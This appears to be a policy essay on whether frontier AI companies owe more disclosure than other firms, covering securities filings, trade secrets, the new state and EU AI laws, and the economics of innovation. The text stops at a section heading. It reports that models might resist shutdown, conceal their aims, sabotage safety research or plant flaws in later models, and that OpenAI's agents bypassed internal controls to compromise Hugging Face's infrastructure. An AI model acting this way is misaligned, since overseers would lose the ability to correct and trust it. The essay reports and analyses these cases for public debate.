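# Do frontier AI companies owe more disclosure than other companies?

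## What companies must disclose, and what frontier AI developers disclose now

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Well before a model's release, the company knows things that outsiders don't, such as what the model can do, how much its own engineers already rely on it, and what went wrong in testing. People who work on AI governance disagree about how much of this the company is obliged to disclose, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to answer the question in law.

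The parity view is that frontier developers owe no more disclosure than the law requires of companies in general. A software firm does not have to publish its source code or disclose a bug that it found and fixed before release, and on this view neither does an AI company. Defenders mainly argue that secrecy gives companies a reason to innovate, that publication would help foreign rivals, that obeying the law gives a company all the legitimacy it needs, and that no company could hide a lead so large that rivals and governments could no longer restrain the company.

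### Three forms of the parity view

Parity, the view that frontier AI developers owe no more disclosure than other companies, may refer to any of three claims. The legal claim is that the law should not give frontier developers disclosure duties beyond those that bind every company. The moral claim is that a developer wrongs nobody by withholding information when the law allows it. The legitimacy claim is that withholding information does not reduce a developer's moral standing to hold and use power over others, which is different from merely having that power.

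A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone who expects legislators to write clumsy rules for a fast-moving technology may oppose every AI disclosure bill and still think a developer wrongs the people it put at risk if it hides a near miss. A company's power can also be illegitimate when nobody is to blame. On many accounts of political authority, people subject to a power must be able to check how its holder uses it, and a company could leave them unable to do so without breaching any duty. The legal claim is about what the law should be, and is already out of date as a description of the law in California.

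The word "disclosure" is too broad for this dispute because it covers four kinds of information. The first is model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, along with the methods that produced them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The second is capability levels, meaning what a model can do in areas such as biology or computer intrusion. The third is internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company whether or not it ever releases the model, along with research speed-up, which is how much faster the developer makes AI progress because AI does part of its research. The fourth is incidents.

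Disclosures also differ in who receives them: the public, investors, a government, or outside evaluators who test models. Public disclosure reaches rivals too. Confidential disclosure goes to a regulator, auditor or evaluator who must keep the information from the public and rivals. A sound argument against publishing a model's weights may not apply to telling a regulator, in confidence, that a model has begun to do most of the company's research.

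### What the general law asks of any company

American companies can generally keep information secret unless a law requires them to disclose it. Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods fit this definition well. Unlike a patent, which gives an inventor about twenty years of exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention, a trade secret requires no registration. The company can sue an employee who takes the information to a competitor, but not a competitor who works it out independently. Protection lasts until the information becomes public, so disclosing it to a regulator who must keep it confidential does not by itself end the protection.

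A private company has to publish very little. A Delaware corporation files its charter and a short yearly report that names its directors, and it notifies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, when it sells shares to private investors. It does not have to publish financial statements. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and the public could read its financial statements that autumn only because it had chosen to sell shares on the stock market.

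Going public changes a company's duties in stages. Before selling shares, the company files a registration statement on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. The company can first submit drafts to SEC staff confidentially. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had done so, and it amended its draft five times, by National Law Review's count, before the public version of October 26. After listing, a company must file quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain events. The standard throughout is materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Between required disclosures, a company may mostly stay silent, even about material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths but not pure silence under the clause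 of the SEC's anti-fraud rule that forbids misleading statements.

Some of these duties are very specific. Officers, for example, have two business days to report the prices at which they sell their company's shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Eight days later, its chief financial officer sold 830,000 of them for about $75 million, and anyone can look up the prices in his filing (Rao, *SEC Form 4*, 2026).

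The closest thing to an incident rule in this body of law covers cybersecurity. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer, that a public company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Under the SEC's definition, an incident must endanger the reporting company's own systems or data. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If both companies had been listed, the event would have counted most clearly as Hugging Face's incident.

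Two other bodies of law apply whether or not a company is publicly listed. All fifty states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, though the details differ by state and there is no comprehensive federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella take to include concealing known security weaknesses and making inaccurate claims about safeguards. Much of the evidence in these cases comes from the company's own claims, so the Commission has less evidence against a developer that says little about safety.

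Together, these rules leave a gap. Suppose a developer finds, while testing an unreleased model, that the model hides its aims from the people supervising it. If no personal data has leaked, no consumer has bought anything and no investor has lost money, Merken and Scarcella conclude that the company may have no clear obligation to tell the public. They also found no reporting system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous behavior when they discover it, although members of Congress have introduced a bill to create one. This baseline applies to all companies, but drug makers, chemical plants and banks must disclose much more under the rules for their industries.

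### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how much a frontier developer can disclose under ordinary disclosure law when it takes that law seriously. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might resist shutdown, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

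The passages on using AI to build AI matter most here because outsiders find information about internal deployment hardest to get. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that research or plant flaws in the training of later models. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing what they are doing.

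A week later, Anthropic disclosed more in its amended filing of November 2, as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported. The company said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that the average engineer was adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. It also said that it might imminently meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, but noted that this was based on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models rather than current ones. The data it uses to track the pace arrive late, so it might recognize an acceleration only after the fact.

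The filing's figures on code volume are a poor measure of research speed-up, since a company can write 45 times as much code without making discoveries 45 times as fast. Anthropic had also published a similar figure before the filing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a company blog post put Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code above 80%. Including such figures in the filing added only legal exposure. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement, while nobody had a comparable remedy for an error in the blog post. The SEC does not check such claims, and the filing's cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the accuracy of its contents.

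A long filing isn't necessarily a candid one, either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for thezvi, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger. In his reading, it discusses existential risk only briefly and treats alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering matter. He also read Anthropic's core business plan as to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, because it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Press coverage gave nearly the opposite impression of the filing. Anthropic put its contractual commitments at $895.4 billion in the November amendment, but Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that a September draft gave no figure for spending on safety.

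Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more basic complaint that the prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products might do to everyone else. He grants that it mentions catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but only as risks to the company. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with the charity Oxfam, and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and the loss of human skills not at all. Some of his examples are weak as criticism of Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people, which was not an Anthropic product. But his structural point still holds, because materiality depends on whether information bears on the value of a share, which excludes harm that falls wholly on strangers and never leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer.

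Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and he finds some support for this in the company's legal form. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct, and it must report periodically on how it has served those people. This support is limited because Delaware law directs that report to the stockholders.

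### The laws written for AI

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law lets companies choose their own safety practices, has them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the means to verify it.

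The public gets two kinds of document. A large developer must publish a framework and review it every year. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, the framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, and governs internal use of its models. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to comparable property damage, which the Act sets at more than $1 billion. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national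 security, but they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit.

Developers must disclose more to the state, in confidence, than to the public. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to BillTrack50. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. *SB 53* exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from the state's public-records law. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, a modest sum for a company with billions in quarterly revenue.

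SB 53 partly fills the gap in the general law. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. No one needs to have been harmed, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it came up in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Much of what safety testers look for therefore does not have to be reported as an incident, though it might still reach the state in a quarterly summary if the company judged it relevant to catastrophic risk. The Act has no separate category for research speed-up, and Ziosi names AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge that California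 has yet to meet.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies. Illinois has SB 315, and Ziosi lists Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

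The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about methods than any of these. Since August 2025, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, give technical information to businesses that build on the model, and keep fuller documentation ready for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this class. Officials who receive this material must respect trade secrets. How far the duties apply to a model that its developer never releases is less settled, since most of them begin when a company puts a model on the market.

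None of these laws requires anyone to publish weights. On paper, legislators have already sorted the information roughly by who receives it. The public gets general descriptions, a government office gets reports of incidents and internal risks, and companies can keep their most valuable secrets. This leaves aside whether the US Constitution allows a state to compel even this much disclosure.

### What developers publish in practice

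Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured what companies make public. They wrote 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The indicators cover topics including the sources of training data, the computing power used, the model's properties and evaluations, and how people use it after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models. Seven prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the information itself. AI agents helped with the search, and people reviewed each item.

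The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Most companies that were scored in both years also fell, including Meta by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. The declines at Google and Anthropic were much smaller than the fall in the average, which was about 17 points, and too small to call a collapse in transparency. Some of the decline in disclosure is clear without the scores. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The team finished scoring before October 2025, and SB 53 may have changed some of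 these numbers since.

The best-known developers rank in the middle of the Index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. They publish many evaluations of capability and risk, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company in the Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and the use and economic impact of models after release. Rivals would benefit from knowing about the data and compute, but it is harder to see what they would gain from learning a model's effect on the economy.

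## The argument that secrecy pays for innovation

An old argument in economics implies that developers do nothing wrong when they keep their training data and computing power secret. Copying research costs much less than doing it, so a company will pay for research only if it can keep the results to itself long enough to earn the money back. If a law forces companies to disclose their results sooner, they will do less research.

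### Why copying discourages research

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is the classic treatment. It describes research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. A buyer who does pay can reproduce the information at almost no cost and undercut the seller. Keeping it inside the company only partly solves the problem, because products reveal something about how they were made and employees change jobs. Arrow concluded that a competitive market will probably spend too little on research.

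Arrow also described a drawback of protecting information, which defenders of secrecy mention less often. Once a discovery exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so society gets the most out of it when everyone can use it for free. Secrecy makes research profitable by preventing this free use. Arrow's reasoning supports only as much secrecy as is needed to make the research worth doing.

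Patents are the usual remedy, and Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, asked why anyone would choose secrecy instead. An invention may be worth too little to justify the cost of a patent. It may be so hard to discover that the inventor expects to keep it secret for longer than a patent would last. Or the patent office may refuse to protect it, even though rivals would need years to work it out. Friedman and colleagues saw an inventor who relies on secrecy as betting that rivals will fail to find the same thing. If a rival finds it within a year, the invention was fairly obvious and the inventor rightly earns little from it. Secrecy suits methods for training AI models well, because many are engineering know-how that is hard to patent, and patenting the others would make them public.

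In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that federal patent law does not displace state trade-secret law. The facts closely fit Arrow's account. A division of Kewanee had spent more than fifteen years and over $1 million learning to grow 17-inch crystals for detecting radiation. Some of its employees left for Bicron, a new competitor, which grew a crystal of the same size within a year.

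Trade-secret law has never guaranteed a lead of any particular length. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and it gives no protection against accidental disclosure, as the article *Secrecy and Patents* points out. Supporters of the parity view object to mandatory publication because the government would be shortening the lead on rivals' behalf.

### How much lead a company can afford to lose

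In an example with invented figures, a developer can spend $1 billion on research that would put it six months ahead of every rival. It would earn an extra $250 million in revenue each month until they caught up.

| What the company must disclose | Lead that remains | Extra revenue | Profit after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| Something that costs it two weeks | 5.5 months | $1.375 billion | $375 million |
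| Something that costs it two months | 4 months | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Something that halves its lead | 3 months | $0.75 billion | A loss of $250 million |

A company won't start a project if it expects disclosure to wipe out half its lead, but it will go ahead if it expects to lose only two weeks. Defenders of secrecy therefore have to show that a particular disclosure helps rivals enough to change the company's decision. Publishing a complete training method might well do that, but reporting that a tester got dangerous biology advice out of a model probably wouldn't.

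The example understates the harm disclosure can do. If the research had cost $1.4 billion, losing two weeks of the lead would have made the project unprofitable, and any rule that shortens leads will stop some projects that were barely worth doing. But the example overstates the case for secrecy in two other ways. Customers who have built products on a model don't all leave the day a rival matches it. The example also assumes that only one company discloses. Information is the main input to producing more information, as Friedman and colleagues note, so a developer would learn from its rivals' disclosures too. If that cut its research costs to $700 million, the project would make money even with a three-month lead.

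Society also doesn't necessarily lose an invention when a company cancels a project. Friedman and colleagues observe that a patent gives the winner of a race the whole reward even if the runner-up was a day behind, in which case society got the invention only a day sooner. Several frontier developers are working on similar problems, so when one drops a project, the public may get the result a few months later instead of never.

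The value of those months depends on whether faster frontier research is a good thing, which the argument assumes. Some of those who would gain most from it have doubts. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of the chief executive's proposals, quotes his statement that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the example above, six weeks of lead are worth $375 million. Anthropic's real figure is unknown, but the company evidently thought it could afford the delay.

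### What studies of secrecy and reporting have found

Friedman and colleagues argued mostly from theory. In the same journal issue, Besen and Raskind (1991) were "less sanguine" about whether intellectual property law is efficient. They wanted more data before accepting either view, and economists have since produced some.

Survey evidence supports the premise that companies rely on secrecy to profit from research. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the share of their innovations for which each form of protection had worked. For new products, the average was about half for secrecy, about the same for being first to market, and about a third for patents. For new production processes, which outsiders rarely see, it was about half for secrecy and under a quarter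 for patents. The survey doesn't show how much research the companies would have done without secrecy, and it covered only manufacturers, three decades ago.

Changes in state law come closer to an experiment. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, at different times. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) used these differences to estimate the act's effect and found that stronger protection went with higher research spending, chiefly among large companies and those in high-technology industries. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) studied another change that strengthened protection, in which some state courts began to let employers block workers from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to disclose secrets. But inventors in those states did worse than inventors elsewhere on patent-based measures of innovation.

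The two results conflict less than they seem to. When the law makes secrecy more attractive, a company may keep inventing but patent less, which makes patents a poor measure of innovation. Contigiani and colleagues thought this explained part of their result, but they put more weight on inventors' motives. An inventor who can't easily change jobs has less reason to impress other employers. Secrecy can therefore encourage a company to fund research while discouraging the inventors it employs. Neither study covered a law that requires companies to publish information.

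*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) provides the best evidence for the parity view. European countries require private companies above certain sizes to publish their financial statements, and the thresholds differ between countries. Germany had such a rule for years but enforced it seriously only from 2007. The study compared companies on either side of the thresholds, and before and after the stricter enforcement in Germany, and found that forced publication discouraged innovation. Rivals, suppliers and customers learned something useful from the accounts, but the benefit was too small to make up for the loss, and innovation became concentrated in a few large companies in each industry.

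If publishing accounts can do this, the innovation argument can't be dismissed as self-serving. But the finding doesn't fully apply to frontier developers. Rivals may first learn that a niche is profitable from a small manufacturer's accounts, whereas they already know there is money in frontier AI. Anthropic has published its accounts anyway, because it wanted to list its shares. None of these studies covers reports on dangerous capabilities, internal deployment or incidents, so how far such reports would discourage AI research remains a matter of judgment.

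### Whether disclosure rules favor large companies

The concentration that Breuer and colleagues found is similar to a problem that David Sacks has complained about for over a year. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and, in September 2026, chaired the president's council of science advisers. In an interview covered in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), he complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" and said that such a regime "will be hard for small companies and startups".

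Compliance is largely a fixed cost. A company needs roughly the same lawyers and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If they cost $5 million a year, a developer with a billion-dollar research project will hardly notice, while a startup with $3 million in the bank will close. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes audits as costs that "a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot". Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a three-person team that is building a tool to screen job applicants and in many places has the same basic duties as a thousand-person company.

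That team is not a frontier developer, though, so laws written for frontier developers can exempt it. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of driving a "state regulatory frenzy", Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

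Sacks has given a reason to think thresholds would work. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that "the two of you have a duopoly on frontier intelligence". If so, a disclosure rule for the frontier will burden two very rich companies and hardly any startups. His remaining objection, that their preferred evaluators would also "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", is a fair one to a badly drawn threshold. A legislature could also lower the threshold later, and a company just below it would have some reason to stay there.

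The Transparency Index offers a little more evidence about fixed costs. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller than Google, finished in the top three with IBM in 2025, so a small company can evidently write a detailed disclosure. They had a commercial reason to do it, since both sell mainly to businesses, and nobody could fine them for a mistake. Complying with a legal duty would cost more than voluntary disclosure, but probably much less than training a frontier model.

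Some of what Sacks opposes is pre-release approval rather than disclosure. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes him calling a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, because models would have to wait for its approval before release. If a company has to wait and its rivals don't, it loses a month of lead, worth $250 million in the example, for every month it waits. A developer that only has to file a report can release its model the same day.

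### Recipes and results

Developers usually defend secrecy about their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. It also described at length how well the model did on professional and academic exams. Arrow's account would predict that a company that has to attract customers without helping competitors will withhold its methods and publicize its results.

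But competition can't explain all of the secrecy. The Transparency Index asked companies to report on themselves for its 2024 edition, and Wan and colleagues report that the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it concerned the computing power behind their flagship models, which is close to the core of how those models are built. If these secrets had been vital, the companies would not have published them just because academics asked. More likely, nobody at the companies had been given a reason to write the information down for outsiders.

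A defender of parity can reply that knowing an approach worked is sometimes as useful to a rival as knowing how it worked. Much research spending goes to approaches that fail. Even without knowing the method, a company that knows an approach has worked elsewhere can stop pursuing alternatives, move its staff and computing power onto the problem, and persist when the first experiments disappoint.

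Now suppose that rivals need six months to reproduce a capability once they know it is possible, and that the developer keeps the model inside the company for three months before launch. If rivals find out at launch, the developer gets a six-month lead. If the law makes the developer announce the capability when it first appears, even without revealing any code, rivals start three months earlier, the lead after launch falls to three months, and the project loses money.

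This is a good argument against requiring immediate public announcements of every new capability. It is much weaker against disclosure at launch, when customers and rivals can test the model. It also depends on rivals not already looking for the same capability. Friedman and colleagues noted that once an invention exists, reproducing it is cheaper but also less rewarding, because later entrants must share the market with the first inventor. They didn't claim to know which effect is larger.

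How much a disclosure helps the public or a rival also depends on its level of detail. If a company discloses that its unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software without help, the public learns of something it may need to prepare for. A rival learns that this is possible, which it probably suspected. Disclosing the training data that produced the skill would help the rival far more and the public hardly at all.

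### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI chose to publish the kind of result that might speed up imitation. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the measure it mainly uses to track pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, developers usually treat such figures as "closely guarded trade secrets".

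The measure is log-perplexity on text the model was not trained on, in this case OpenAI's internal code. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to get what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model.

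OpenAI's post doesn't describe the models' data, design or computing budget, but rivals did learn something from it about where to spend their money. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward and a further gap to the company's next internal model. A rival that had concluded pretraining was exhausted now has a reason to reconsider. Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

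Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. He argued that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI released them, and that Anthropic should release its own. Microsoft followed OpenAI, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test text, which it used with OpenAI's permission. That is roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

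Calvin's inference is only partly right. The release shows that one company could withstand disclosure at a time it chose, when the numbers were flattering. A company that had fallen behind might lose customers or investors by publishing the same measurement. Friedman and colleagues usefully compare disclosure to countries admitting each other's military attachés. A country that lets foreign professionals look around can show its strength more credibly than by boasting, and it still keeps some of its secrets. OpenAI may also have wanted to show its strength, in addition to the motive it gave.

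Anthropic's failure to publish a matching figure is also weak evidence that the figure is a valuable secret. As thezvi explains, the company was in the quiet period after its share sale until December 14, and publishing the number might lead to awkward questions in court about why it was missing from the prospectus. Securities law can discourage a company from disclosing information it would otherwise be willing to share.

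The episode does show that a developer can publish a fairly precise measure of its progress, even on unreleased models, without revealing how it made that progress. Anyone who makes the innovation argument has to explain why a less precise statement about the same models would be ruinous, and OpenAI's conduct makes that harder to explain.

### Disclosure in confidence

Rivals can't copy information that a developer shares only with a regulator or an evaluator who keeps it confidential. The developer in the example would then keep its six-month lead and its $500 million profit, less the cost of writing the report. Amodei's proposals of November 30, 2026 rely on this kind of confidential disclosure. According to Hot Air's summary, developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would share the sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators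 without necessarily publishing it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make the general case for sorting disclosures by audience. They write about automated decisions, such as screening job applicants, and argue that trade secrecy justifies much less concealment once a law can send different information to different people. They also warn that a company may claim trade secrecy to hide bad decisions, so nobody should accept the claim without checking it. They think companies can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of training data without harming innovation, but this would not suit frontier developers, because those characteristics may be a large part of what a competitor needs to build a similar model.

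The remaining danger is a leak, and the example gives a rough idea of how likely one would have to be to make the project not worthwhile. If a leak would halve the lead, confidential disclosure reduces expected revenue by $0.75 billion times the probability of a leak, and the project stays worthwhile until that probability reaches two in three. If a leak would eliminate the lead, the limit is one in three. A careful regulator should keep the probability far below either limit. However, projects with thinner margins could tolerate less risk, and a company that shares many secrets with many people has more chances of a leak.

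Secrets can leak without being stolen. Arrow's point about employees who change jobs also applies to evaluators, since the people best qualified to inspect one developer are attractive hires for another. Amodei has suggested METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an evaluator, but Sacks objects that it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Sacks was alleging bias, but a rival of Anthropic could also reasonably worry that its own secrets would leak. The rival would have less to worry about if it could refuse an evaluator with ties to a competitor, if evaluators had to wait before joining another developer, and if they took away findings about what a model can do while the training methods stayed on the developer's own machines.

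## The argument that disclosure helps foreign rivals

A developer loses money if an evaluator takes its secrets to a competitor, but if a foreign intelligence service gets them, a hostile government may gain a weapon, and no lawsuit can undo that. So people who don't care about developers' profits can still want developers to publish little. Amodei (2026) calls for slower and more closely supervised development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

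Three claims support this position. Published technical detail can help a foreign company copy a model or a foreign spy steal it. Spies can use published capability levels to choose which company to attack. And news that one developer is ahead can make its rivals race and neglect safety. A person can accept one claim and reject the others, because each concerns a different kind of information.

### Copying and theft

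Publishing a model's weights would give rivals the model itself, but no disclosure law so far requires it. Publishing weights isn't always dangerous, and Anthropic, which keeps its own models' weights secret, calls open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Training methods are nearly as sensitive as weights, since a rival with enough chips and engineers could use them to build a similar model.

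A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights or knowing how its developer trained it. In distillation, a company sends a very large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to answer in the same way. The answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

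In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly sent requests through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around American developers' restrictions, and allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money.

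IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* collects the developers' own figures. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach. Anthropic has since counted campaigns by seven labs. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot AI, which has previously denied building its models through distillation.

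The Chinese government dismissed the American claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become common in Chinese industry, but also noted that the practice isn't illegal and can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The published figures don't show how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Still, the accusations come from several sources and are specific enough to take seriously.

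The distillation accusations do little to support secrecy about safety, however. The accused companies got their material by using products that American developers sell. A report on an accident or a dangerous test result would give them nothing comparable. Hiding the reasoning that a model produces on its way to an answer does help against distillation. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Evaluators want to see this reasoning when they check a model for deception, but a developer can show it to them and still hide it from customers.

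Theft of the weights would be far worse than distillation, because the thief would have the whole model. Anthropic's prospectus lists state-sponsored hackers, company insiders and people who take jobs under a false identity among those who might try to get its secrets, according to CBS News. Anthropic delayed its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

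The newsletter techtrenches.dev complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. It still argues that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic said there that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. If so, the company feared theft enough to give up part of its lead to improve its defenses, and it told the public what it was doing.

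### Hiding the defenses

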